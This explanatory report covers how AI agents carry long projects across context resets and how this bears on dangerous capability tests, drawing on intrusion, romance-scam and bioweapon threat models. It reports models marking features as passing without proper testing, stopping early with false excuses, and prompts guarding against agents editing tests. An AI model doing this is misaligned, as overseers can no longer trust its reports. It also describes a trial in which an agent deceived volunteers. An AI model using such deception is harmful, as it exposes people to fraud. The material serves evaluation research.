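# How AI agents carry a project across sessions, resets and weeks, and what this means for dangerous capability assessment

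## What is project state, and which conditions do short tests leave out?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools. It can search files, run programs, send messages or fill in forms, and it chooses each step after reading the result of the last. Some agents now take on projects that last for days or weeks, and these rarely run without interruption. The agent's working text fills up, its process restarts, a colleague takes over, or it has to wait for somebody to answer an email. Persistence is the ability to keep a project moving towards its goal through such interruptions. Businesses want it because much office work is long and often interrupted. It matters for safety because some harmful projects are too, while most tests of dangerous abilities give a model one short, uninterrupted task.

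### The agent and its context window

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLMs are large language models). Software around the model, called the harness, sends it a text containing the instructions, the available tools and everything that has happened so far. If the model's reply calls for a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the text and sends the whole text again.

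The model keeps nothing between passes. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the input to each turn contains all the previous conversation plus the new message. Continuity therefore depends entirely on the text that the harness resends. That text has a maximum size, the context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or fragments of words). Anthropic's newest models take up to a million tokens, or roughly 2,500 pages, based on the figure of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* Instructions, tool definitions, documents and the model's own reasoning all count towards the total, and an agent that reads web pages and program output at every step can fill that space.

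Larger windows help less than one might expect. These models are transformers, in which every token can attend to every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of token pairs to relate. Most training texts are also short, which gives models less practice with connections between distant tokens. According to Anthropic, the result is "context rot", in which recall becomes less accurate as the window fills. The decline is gradual and milder in some models than in others, but the company's engineers expect it to affect windows of every size for the foreseeable future.

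When the text reaches the limit, an answer in progress breaks off, and a request that is already too long returns an error. Harnesses therefore usually act earlier. Many use compaction, in which the model summarizes its history and continues from the summary. Others end the session and start a new one. A session here means one continuous run of an agent, from a fresh start to its end or its next context reset, and a context reset is the loss of the working text. (Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* instead uses "session" for the stored log of events, which outlives the working text.) VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the software that surrounds models, calls this the continuity problem. Anything that must carry over has to be stored outside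 the model as external state, in notes, files, databases or the like.

### What there is to carry over

Suppose a school canteen asks an agent to buy a new dishwasher. This invented case follows the outline of one in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Kiran Prakash, 2026), in which a stock-ordering agent collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods.

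On day 1 the canteen agent asks three suppliers for quotes on a dishwasher. The last quote arrives on day 3, and the agent recommends a machine at £7,800, a price the supplier will hold until day 7. The school's finance officer approves the purchase on day 5. The agent places the order that afternoon, with delivery promised for day 15, and books a plumber for day 16. On day 14 the supplier writes that the machine will not arrive until day 20. The agent moves the plumber to day 21 and warns the canteen manager. The dishwasher is running one day before term starts.

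Suppose a session ended on the evening of day 5. Whoever continued the purchase, whether the same model in a new session, another model or a person, would need the project state, which is everything they must know or have to carry on.

| Part of the project state | In the purchase, on the evening of day 5 |
|---|---|
| Goal | A working dishwasher before term starts on day 22 |
| Limits | At most £9,000; the finance officer must approve any change in price |
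| Progress | Three quotes received, one chosen and approved, order placed |
| Open questions | Does the machine fit the kitchen's drain? The supplier has not replied |
| Credentials | Access to the purchasing mailbox and the supplier's ordering site |
| Commitments | The order; the plumber's visit; a promise to warn the manager of delays |
| Pending events | The supplier's reply, the delivery, the invoice |

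A good summary of the conversation would cover only part of the project state. The successor needs the login itself, because a note that it exists doesn't give access. The plumber's visit stays in the plumber's diary whether or not the agent's notes mention it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep lasting state, also counts more than what is ordinarily called memory. It includes task ledgers, permissions, credentials, the conditions that should trigger an action, and effects the agent has already caused in the outside world. One of its examples is a partly completed purchase.

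They also treat each item as having, besides its content, a source, a scope, an authority behind it, and consequences that may or may not be reversible. "Price approved" is a poor note by this standard because it leaves out who approved the price, what amount they approved, and whether the approval still holds if the supplier adds a delivery charge.

### Three durations

People describe both the dishwasher purchase and a large programming job as "long" tasks for an agent, and they mean different things by it.

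One meaning is the time a skilled human would need to do the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses this meaning in its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the figure expresses how difficult a task is, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Many readers mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Combining many small tasks doesn't make a longer one either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. The canteen's purchase would take a competent administrator perhaps four hours.

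A different measure is the total amount of text the agent processes. Say the purchase takes 60 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens of emails, product sheets and replies. The history ends at 120,000 tokens, about 300 pages, which fits comfortably in one window. But the harness resends the history at every step, so the model reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 60) tokens, or about 3.7 million, over the whole project. This total counts against a token budget, which is a cap that an evaluator or customer may put on all the text a model reads and writes in one attempt.

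The purchase also takes three weeks of calendar time, nearly all of it spent waiting. Prakash describes the same pattern of short bursts of activity between long gaps, and notes that "long horizon" in this sense is unrelated to the benchmark figure for how long an agent can work without interruption.

So the purchase takes little human effort and a modest amount of text, but many days. Moving a large codebase to a new system is nearly the opposite. It may represent weeks of skilled work and overflow the context window many times, yet Anthropic lists such migrations among tasks that take an agent tens of minutes to several hours of continuous running. An agent that handles the migration well has shown that it can cope with a lot of text, but not that it would notice on day 14 that a late delivery disrupts a booking it made on day 5.

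### From a threat model to a component test

A dangerous capability assessment is a judgement, based on tests and other evidence, of whether a model could cause or enable serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a similar term in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which covers procedures for finding out whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security, for instance by helping with weapons of mass destruction or advanced cyberattacks.

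Such an assessment starts from a threat model, a description of who could cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), developers build one by mapping the pathways that lead from a model to a severe outcome. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes how to turn a pathway into a test. The evaluator identifies the decision the test should inform, picks the relevant threat model, derives the capabilities the model would need, and sets a threshold above which each becomes dangerous. In the paper's worked example, the threat is software developers with no security training who want to attack critical infrastructure, and the decision is whether to allow a model to be deployed.

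Evaluators can seldom run the whole pathway. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites ethics and cost as the obstacles. Evaluators instead use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the harmful ability, and often component tests, each of which covers one step of the pathway in isolation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that performance on proxies does not always predict what happens in the real setting. It recommends measuring how similar a proxy is to the task of concern, and showing that proxies predict results on closely similar tasks before extending the findings to more distant ones. Such a measure should include timing, because a two-hour exercise can closely match the subject matter of a three-week operation but hardly resemble the way its work is spread over time.

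### What drops out of a short test

To turn the dishwasher purchase into a short test, an evaluator would probably give the model a written brief, a mailbox that already holds three quotes, an approval button that returns "yes" within a second, and an ordering page. The run would end when the model placed the order. This would be a fair test of whether the model can compare offers and keep to a budget, but it would leave out much of what makes the real purchase awkward.

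A short test has no context resets. The whole run fits in one window, so the £9,000 limit from the first message is still in the text when the model places the order. The agent never has to decide what to save. Anthropic observes that it is difficult to know which parts of the text later turns will need.

Short tests also leave out handoffs. In the real purchase, the finance officer decides based on a note the agent wrote, and another agent or a staff member might take over the job on day 10. Somebody then has to work out what the newcomer lacks. METR (2026) acknowledged a related limit in January: all the tasks in its suite were self-contained and none involved back-and-forth with a human, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration.

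The instant "yes" also removes the wait for approval. For two days the real agent has nothing to do and may not be running, so something must restart it, such as an incoming email, a scheduled check or a person. If that trigger fails, the project stops without any visible error. While waiting, an agent can also order before the approval arrives or send the same request twice. Prakash adds faults in the surroundings, such as messages that arrive late, twice or never.

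Short tests also leave out changes that the agent did not cause. In a longer project, a supplier may raise its price after the order, a quote may lapse, or an employee with signing authority may leave. The note "delivery on day 15" was correct when the agent wrote it and wrong nine days later, though nobody had made a mistake. Ding and colleagues call the resulting failure a stale commitment, in which the agent resumes an obligation whose preconditions have changed. Similarly, an action that someone authorised last week may no longer be allowed today. A test environment where only the agent's actions change anything cannot produce these failures.

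These conditions can occur separately. Compaction can happen during a single busy afternoon. Three weeks of waiting erase nothing by themselves, because a harness could store the purchase's 120,000 tokens and resend them all on day 14. But a longer project has more chances for a restart or a change of staff, and more time for facts to go out of date.

Tests normally leave these conditions out. Ding and colleagues observe that developers usually build, deploy and evaluate agents in episodes, with everything reset after each one. Some evaluators state this limit openly. For example, *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing the dangerous capabilities of language models, excludes long-horizon autonomous behaviour from its threat model.

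### Why the steps do not add up to the project

If a pathway has ten steps and an agent passes the test for each step 95% of the time, its chance of completing all ten is about 60% (0.95^10), assuming the steps are independent and the agent gets no second attempts.

The assumption hides a larger difficulty. The chance of completing a project is

P(whole) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given what step 1 left behind) × … × P(step n, given what all earlier steps left behind).

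A component test instead measures the chance of passing one step from a tidy starting point that the evaluator prepared. Suppose the canteen agent passes separate tests for requesting quotes, comparing them, obtaining approval, ordering, and rescheduling a tradesman. On day 14, a fresh session opens the supplier's email about the delay, finds no mention of a plumber in the notes, and files the email without rescheduling the plumber. The agent is able to reschedule a plumber, but in the test the evaluator had told it in the brief that a tradesman was booked.

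Component scores may also understate what an agent can carry through. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, warns that a strong score on a reasoning task does not establish reliable planning or execution, but adds that several moderate abilities may support effective action when a suitable workflow combines them. Over three weeks, the agent has time for second attempts, and a human partner can supply whatever its notes lack.

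Running the full sequence shows whether the agent reached the end, but not why it failed if it didn't. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, study security tasks in which later actions depend on information or access that the agent found much earlier. They argue that an agent that never found the information has shown nothing about its ability to retain it. They therefore place checkpoints along the task and record whether each run reached the point where the ability being tested is first needed. In one task, the agent must observe a value, carry out 2, 8 or 20 compulsory actions, and then use the value, so only runs in which the agent observed the value can show whether it can carry it forward.

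Failing a component test can support a stronger conclusion about risk than passing one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how to structure an argument that a system is safe enough, reasons that if a model cannot do well-chosen proxy tasks, the corresponding risk is of no concern. That inference can hold for a single step if the pathway cannot be completed without that step and the evaluators tried hard to bring out the model's best performance. Passing the tests does not similarly establish that the risk is of concern, and the template concedes that, because abilities interact, combined task scores may not capture the full breadth of what a model can do in the real world.

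## Which harmful projects need continuity over days or weeks?

The risk added by an agent's persistence depends on how long the harmful project takes and on who or what keeps track of it while it is under way. Both vary widely between breaking into an organisation's network, winning people's trust to defraud them, and working towards a biological weapon.

### Who can hold the state

A human operator can keep track of a project's state and brief the agent again after each session ends. The agent can also keep the state in its own notes, or the state can be stored in the environment, as it is in the plumber's diary in the canteen's purchase.

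Most projects rely on some mix of the agent's notes, a human operator and lasting access to a system, and the mix affects how much depends on the model. The quality of the notes depends on the agent's judgement about what to save, but an attentive operator can make up for bad notes, and a stolen password keeps working until somebody changes it.

Cyberattacks still rely mostly on people, rather than AI agents, to keep track of progress over days or weeks. Rapid7, a security company, says in its press release *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* that attackers have adopted AI agents more slowly than the technology would allow. Exceptions include the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

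### Intrusion into a network

An intruder gets into a network, explores it while gaining access to more of it, and then pursues a goal such as copying data, locking files for a ransom or staying to spy. Companies that investigate break-ins measure the time from entry to discovery, which they call dwell time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in the previous year's edition. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that carried out the investigations, attributes the rise largely to a group of intruders who stay hidden for longer, often in devices at the edge of a network, which standard monitoring tends to miss.

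Spies stay much longer than the typical intruder. The median stay was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they no longer have the record of how it got in.

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports that intruders went undetected for a median of only three days, across 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. The figure is probably this low partly because Sophos was already monitoring most of these networks. It found intruders on those networks after a median of two days, compared with five in the cases where its emergency response team came in from outside. Most of the cases also involved organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, which may interest spies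 less.

Neither median measures how long anybody worked. Dwell time includes idle days, and it leaves out the intruders whom nobody has found.

Some of the idle time is deliberate. Attackers in the Sophos cases launched 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours, when fewer people were likely to be watching. Other gaps come before the intrusion, because a criminal may steal a password long before anyone uses it.

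Whoever continues after such a gap needs to know which systems the intruder can reach, what they have already searched and what they are looking for. The compromised network itself preserves much of what else is needed. Kutscher describes backdoors that survive both restarts and standard clean-up work. A new session could use this access without repeating the work of gaining it, if there were a record of it. But the session could not learn from the network what the operation was for, or why an earlier session had decided to leave a particular machine alone.

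Some intrusions need no continuity. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first system they entered to another. The fastest took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of entry. An agent could complete a theft like that in one session, so a short test would represent it fairly well.

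The usual pace is slower. In the Sophos cases, data left the network about 79 hours after the attack began, and the attack was discovered within the next two hours. But it is unclear how many of those hours the work required, since attackers sleep and may have other victims. An agent that worked through the night might need only a fraction of the time, so continuity across days could become less important for ordinary data theft as agents take over more of the work.

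Published threat models seldom put durations on their pathways. One exception comes from the research organisation RAND. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study of how AI developers can protect their technical secrets, use a scale of five attackers taken from an earlier RAND report:

| Attacker, at most comparable to | Time on the operation | Budget, up to |
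|---|---|---|
| One person with some security expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| A hundred specialists with a state's resources | A year | $10 million |
| A thousand leading specialists with a state's resources | Years | $1 billion |

The scale describes how much skilled effort an attacker can bring to one operation, but it does not show how much of the months is spent working and how much waiting. If an agent supplied the labour, one person might achieve in days what the scale assigns to a professional working for several weeks. The 122 days of a typical espionage case would not shrink in the same way, because spies usually want to stay inside the target's systems.

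### Fraud that builds trust

*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler et al., 2025) sorts scams by how long the criminal must engage with the victim. Fake prize notifications can go out to huge numbers of people and collect payments with hardly any conversation. A fake technical support agent has to keep the victim engaged until they hand over access or money, but this rarely takes more than a few days. Both scams usually bring in less than $2,000 per victim. Scammers who spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance can take tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Romance scams are common enough that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made them one of three scenarios in its fraud tests.

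For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the criminal compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia, that run such scams on an industrial scale. Many were trafficking victims forced to work there. The insiders said that junior workers contact strangers, drop the unpromising ones and build trust with the rest over weeks or months. The junior workers then hand each victim to senior staff, who take the money. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on the stages before the handoff.

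Spokoyny and colleagues built a system that plays the victim in these frauds, and it talked with 568 scammer accounts over 49 days in the summer of 2025. Conversations with at least ten turns lasted 7.8 days on average, and the longest lasted 46.3 days. Successful frauds must last longer, because the system ran for only those 49 days and its invented victims never paid. Scammers typically brought up cryptocurrency or payment services only after about 75 messages, whereas the average conversation ended after 44.

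*Money sent to romance scammers jumps 37 percent in a year* (2026), from the British bank TSB, covers victims who sent money. On average, they lost £7,500 in 11 payments, with 95 days between the first and the last, or roughly one payment every nine or ten days. One customer made almost 50 payments over 42 months. A few cases that long can raise the average, but the 95 days also exclude the courtship before the first payment, which TSB says often takes several months.

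Nearly all of this time passes between messages. In a 28-day conversation that Spokoyny and colleagues reproduce, the scammer and the supposed victim exchanged only a dozen messages in the first five days. The scammer has to remember the invented persona's life story, the victim's circumstances, what each has promised the other and how far the plan has advanced. Scammers also asked to switch platforms in 63% of cases, and after a switch they still need the history from the old platform.

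In fraud, the agent's environment includes a victim who remembers earlier conversations. The victim's trust survives a reset of the agent's context, which helps the agent continue the fraud. The victim also remembers details, such as the "beautician" having a sister in Kyiv, and these help only if the agent remembers them too.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an agent could keep track of a conversation over several days. Twenty-two volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent. Each morning the harness gave the agent a new prompt containing its persona, its goals, an agenda for the day, a summary of every previous day and the last 20 messages. A separate component restarted the conversation after a long silence if the volunteer seemed open to it. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded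 46% of the volunteers and the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the agent more.

Simple daily summaries were enough to sustain a deceptive relationship for a week. The trial was small, and the human partners had only six hours of training, so the comparison with professional fraudsters is weak. The trial's short length is a larger limitation for assessing continuity. By the last morning, the agent was working from six summaries. A relationship as long as the average TSB case would produce about 95, and a detail from the first week would have to survive in one of them for three months.

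So far, the criminals have relied on people to keep track of what has happened with each victim. Gressel and colleagues heard of no operation that had completely automated the trust-building stage. Workers commonly pasted a victim's messages into ChatGPT and asked it to draft a reply, so the model received only the history they supplied.

Insiders said cost was the main barrier to full automation, because forced labour was cheaper than paying for access to a model. That barrier may be lower than they thought. Spokoyny and colleagues ran a decoy system whose language model cost about $2 a day at peak use, although human reviewers also checked its conversations. Gressel and colleagues expect the gangs to keep the final stage for experienced staff even with automation, because one mistake there can waste weeks of preparation.

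### Biological weapons work

Work towards a biological weapon begins with planning and design at a desk. Somebody then has to take the physical steps of obtaining materials, working in a laboratory, and producing and using the weapon.

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives times for some of the desk work. Designing a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA commonly used in genetic engineering, used to take weeks and may now take days with AI help. Models can also write a detailed laboratory protocol in seconds, which would take an expert several hours. The models AISI had tested by then still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, for instance because they joined the parts in the wrong order.

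No comparable figure exists for a whole biological weapons project. Investigators can take a median over hundreds of intrusions a year, but few biological weapons projects are known, and the people behind them worked in secret. The total time would also depend heavily on the people involved and what they were attempting. Still, a project that includes deliveries and growing living material takes longer than an afternoon. Even harmless laboratory bacteria commonly need a night to form visible colonies, and a failed experiment means repeating the wait.

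In lab work, the person at the bench is the natural one to keep track of the project's state, because a language model cannot handle a test tube. That person knows what arrived yesterday and what went wrong last week. Stored samples also preserve some of the state, since they remain whether or not anyone remembers making them, though an unlabelled sample may be useless.

The model would probably act as an adviser whom someone consults repeatedly. AISI found that models gave better help than human experts with experiments that had gone wrong. But good advice on day 30 may depend on what the person did on day 12. A trained scientist can use a notebook to report the relevant facts to a model with no memory of earlier sessions. A novice needs the advice more but is less likely to know which facts are relevant. An assistant that kept its own record of the work and asked about gaps in it could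 therefore help a novice more than an assistant that started afresh each time.

The table summarises the three threat models, with criminal intrusions and espionage on separate lines because their durations differ so much.

| Threat model | Duration | Waiting periods | Holders of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal intrusion | Minutes in the fastest cases (Salivio); a median of 3 days until discovery in mostly smaller organisations (Sophos) | Between the theft of a password and its use; until nights and weekends | Operators; access and tools left in the network |
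| Espionage | A median of 122 days until discovery, and nearly 400 with one backdoor (Kutscher) | Until new information appears | Lasting access in the network; operators, who know what they are looking for |
| Trust-building fraud | 7.8 days on average with decoy victims (Spokoyny and colleagues); 95 days from first to last payment (TSB) | Between messages; overnight; between payments | Operators and chat histories; the agent's notes in one trial; the victim's memory |
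| Biological weapons work | No reliable total; weeks cut to days for one design task (AISI) | Deliveries; growth; repeated experiments | The person at the bench; laboratory notes; stored samples |

### Which delays can speed remove?

If work and waiting alternate, the calendar time of a project is

T = W/s + D,

where W is the time the work takes at human speed, s is how many times faster the agent works, and D is the waiting that remains however fast it works. Take a project with 10 days of work and 20 days of waiting. An agent that works 100 times as fast as a person cuts the total from 30 days to 20.1. Any further gain in speed can save at most another tenth of a day.

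Reading, writing code, searching files and drafting messages are all part of W. A project that consists almost entirely of such work can shrink from weeks to hours, so it may no longer need to continue overnight, let alone through a change of staff. It may still overflow the context window, because working faster doesn't reduce the amount of text produced.

It is easy to put too much into D, because what looks like time spent waiting for other people can be largely a matter of organisation. Criminals who break into networks often pass the access on to another group, which carries out the ransomware attack. Kutscher reports that the median time between entry and this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's preferred tools during the original break-in, which removes the delay by putting the necessary state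 into the environment beforehand. Agents that coordinate with one another might remove other delays of this kind.

An agent has less control over how quickly a victim replies. It can answer in a second, but the other person may be at work or asleep, or may want a few days to think about an investment. Gressel and colleagues also slowed their agent down, with simulated typing, random pauses of several minutes and nights offline, because instant replies would have exposed it as a machine. Trust may also take a certain number of days or weeks to build, but their trial did not vary the length of the relationship, so it cannot show how many.

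Physical processes also limit how fast a project can move. Parcels take time to deliver, and a culture grows at the rate its biology and conditions allow. Better planning can reduce how often somebody has to wait, for example by avoiding a failed experiment or ordering everything at once. This makes D smaller but cannot bring it to zero.

Attackers choose some of their delays. A ransomware group that waits for the weekend could strike on Tuesday morning instead, but with a greater risk that someone notices and intervenes. Espionage, by contrast, requires continued access, because an intruder who wants to read next month's emails must still be in the system next month.

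An agent can't shorten these waits by working faster, but it can work on other projects in the meantime. Some of the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied were already trying out having one worker use a language model to answer several victims at once. Each fraud would take as long as before, but the same worker could run more of them. An agent would also have to keep track of more project state. With 50 victims, it would have to keep 50 histories separate, because a message sent to the wrong victim could ruin that relationship.

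Like the canteen's purchase, these frauds may involve little work on any given day. The volunteers in the week-long trial had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, or an hour and three-quarters over the week. An agent could carry on such a fraud for months without working for long at a time, as long as it resumed each day where it had left off.

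## How does an agent resume a project after its context is gone?

After an agent loses its context, the model continues from whatever the harness puts into the next context window. For a small project like the canteen's dishwasher purchase, the harness could store the whole history and resend it. Larger projects outgrow the window, so the model, the agent's instructions or the developer must determine what to keep. The usual methods differ in what determines this and when, and developers often combine several.

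### Compaction

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compacts its history when its context window is nearly full. The harness sends the history to the model with an instruction to summarise it. According to Anthropic, the model keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops redundant tool output. The agent then continues its work in a new window that starts with the summary and the five files it used most recently.

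The model has to write the summary before it is clear what the rest of the project will require. A summary of the dishwasher purchase might include the machine, the price and the delivery date but omit that the plumber wants two days' notice of any change, and nobody would notice until day 14. Anthropic advises engineers to test their summarising instructions on records of complicated runs, first making sure the summaries capture everything relevant and then cutting what isn't needed. A less drastic option is to delete only the raw results of old tool calls, such as the full text of a product sheet the agent has already compared with the others.

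Similar compression happens when a main agent delegates work. A sub-agent may read tens of thousands of tokens, but the main agent sees only its summary of one or two thousand.

Compaction permanently loses information only if the harness discards the original. Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, keeps the full log of events outside the context window. According to Anthropic, the harness can fetch any stretch of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. An agent could recover the plumber's request this way, but only if it suspected there was something to look for.

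### Notes for a successor

An agent can also write notes to a file while it works, either when it sees fit or when its instructions require it, and read them in a later session. Anthropic describes Claude doing this while playing a Pokémon video game over thousands of steps. Without instructions on how to organise its memory, Claude kept tallies of its training progress, mapped the areas it had explored and recorded which attacks worked against which opponents. After a context reset, it read the notes and continued multi-hour training sequences.

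Some notes have to apply in every session. Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md into the context window at the start of each session, before the agent searches for anything. The canteen's £9,000 limit would belong in this file, because an agent that has forgotten the limit has no reason to search for it.

Notes contain only what the agent thought was worth writing down, and if a session crashes before the agent writes its notes, they will have a gap. Notes also tend to record conclusions without the evidence for them. For example, the note "Supplier B is cheapest" doesn't show whether the agent included delivery charges, and the agent that resumes the project can't ask, because the session that made the comparison no longer exists.

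### A harness for work in shifts

Justin Young's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) shows how to combine notes with a task list and version control. It compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Its main example is a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website.

Compaction alone was not enough for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model to build a production-quality application when it ran in a loop with only a one-line request. The model tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, it would start a fresh session, see that much of the software existed, and declare the job done.

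In Anthropic's solution, the first session only sets up the project. An "initializer agent" expands the request into a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and an initial status of failing. The agent also writes a script that starts the application, creates a progress file and sets up git, a version control system. Git stores snapshots of the project's files, called commits, each with a message describing the change.

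A "coding agent" takes over in every later session. It has the same tools and harness as the initializer, and only its opening prompt differs. Each session begins with a routine:

1. Confirm which directory it is working in, because it may edit files only there.
2. Read the progress file and the recent git messages to find out what earlier sessions did.
3. Read the feature list and choose the most important unfinished feature.
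4. Start the application and test its basic functions, for example by opening a chat and sending a message.

The test at the end of the routine checks the records against the software itself. If the previous session left the application broken, the agent can repair it before building on it. The agent then works on its one chosen feature, tests it, commits the change and updates the progress file.

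The feature list makes it harder to mistake a half-built application for a finished one, as long as nobody tampers with it. The prompts therefore allow the coding agent to change only the status of each feature, and strongly warn it against deleting or editing the tests. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to improperly overwrite JSON than an ordinary text document.

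A status of "passing" is still only as reliable as the test behind it. Claude often marked features complete without testing them properly. Results improved greatly once it had browser tools and was told to try each feature as a user would. Even then, it couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

Git lets the agent undo a bad change and return to a version that worked. The history shows what changed, but gives the reason only if the agent put it in the commit message. Git also covers only files, so an agent buying a dishwasher could use it to restore yesterday's notes, but not to unsend an email or cancel the plumber.

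Several agents can share such records. In another Anthropic project, parallel agents each worked on their own copy of a git repository and sent finished work to a common one. To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file to a shared folder, and the others left that task alone. This system needs a way to handle crashed agents, since their claims look the same as those of agents that are still working.

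Developers also use a cruder remedy for agents that stop early, called the "Ralph loop". As Anthropic describes it, the loop restarts the agent whenever it finishes, with a prompt asking whether the work is done. Models sometimes stop partway with an excuse, saying, for example, that it is getting late, but when challenged they admit that the work doesn't meet the specification and continue.

Young expected the lessons to carry over to fields such as scientific research and financial modelling. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a similar approach to scientific programming tasks that take several days. The approach combines lasting memory with test oracles, which are trusted references an agent can check its results against.

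### Fresh starts and summaries

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) compares compacting an agent's history with starting again. Some models showed what the company calls "context anxiety", in which they began wrapping up their work as they approached what they took to be the limit of the context window. Compaction didn't reliably cure this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. A context reset did reliably cure it, by clearing the window completely and starting a fresh agent with a file describing the current state and the next steps.

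After a reset, the agent depends entirely on that file, and resetting uses extra tokens and time. Anthropic considered resets essential for Sonnet 4.5 because its context anxiety was so strong. Opus 4.5 largely did not show this behaviour, so the company dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. In its account of Managed Agents, Anthropic calls the old resets "dead weight" for the newer model.

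The new harness instead divided the work among three agents that communicated through files. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the software, and an evaluator used the finished application in a browser and reported faults. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on the criteria for calling it done, and one stage had 27 of them.

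Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent by having both build a program for making video games. The single agent's version looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison is hard to generalise, because it involved one application and the harness's designer judged the results. It also can't show how much of the improvement came from better handoffs, since the harness also added planning and testing.

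When Opus 4.6 arrived, Anthropic removed more of the structure. The generator no longer had to work on one feature at a time, and it built a music production program for more than two hours without losing coherence. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. Anthropic kept the planner because the generator built a less ambitious application without it. The evaluator still found serious omissions, including a record button that didn't record.

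Models since Opus 4.5 seem not to need deliberate resets for coding jobs of a few hours. They may still face unplanned resets, because a process can crash or a different agent can take over, regardless of how the model behaves near the end of its context window. The agent in the four-hour run also never had to wait for anyone to reply.

### Searchable memory

A project that runs for months can produce more notes than an agent can read at the start of each session. A searchable store lets the agent load only some of them. Many applications search using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The harness compares the embedding of the new message with those of the stored passages and adds the closest matches to the context window before the model runs.

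Alternatively, the agent can search for material itself, keeping file names, saved queries or links in its context window and opening them when needed. Claude Code searches files this way, so it doesn't rely on an index that may be out of date. Anthropic notes that this is slower than retrieving prepared material, and that an agent with poor guidance can fill its window with the results of fruitless searches.

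In both cases the agent may miss a note it needs because the note has little in common with what the agent is working on. On day 14 of the purchase, the supplier emails to say the machine will be late. The email closely matches the notes on the machine and its delivery, but the agent needs the note that reads "plumber, day 16, 9 a.m." A better note would state the dependency: "The plumber comes the day after the delivery; if the delivery moves, move the plumber."

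Search can also return an old fact alongside its replacement. "Delivery on day 15" and "delivery on day 20" are nearly identical in meaning, and the agent can't tell which is current unless the entries are dated. Anthropic offers a process called "dreaming", which it says helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes.

### Saving every step and waiting for an event

All the methods so far depend on somebody restarting the agent. With durable execution, the runtime, the software that runs the agent's program, does this instead. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* explains that the runtime saves the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again from the beginning, using the saved results instead of repeating those steps, until it reaches the point where it stopped.

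The program reads this record before the model does. The record must also include the model's replies, because a model that receives the same text twice may choose a different action the second time. Similarly, in Managed Agents, the harness writes each event to a log as it happens. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event.

Waiting makes further demands. Restate's *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution*, from a company that sells software for this purpose, lists several:

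- After a restart, the process must still know which approvals, replies and timers it is waiting for. An ordinary "sleep" command in a program fails here, because it disappears with the process.
- A timer must continue with the time it had left instead of starting over.
- The process should use no computing resources while it waits, even if an approval takes a month.
- The code that resumes must be the same code that paused.

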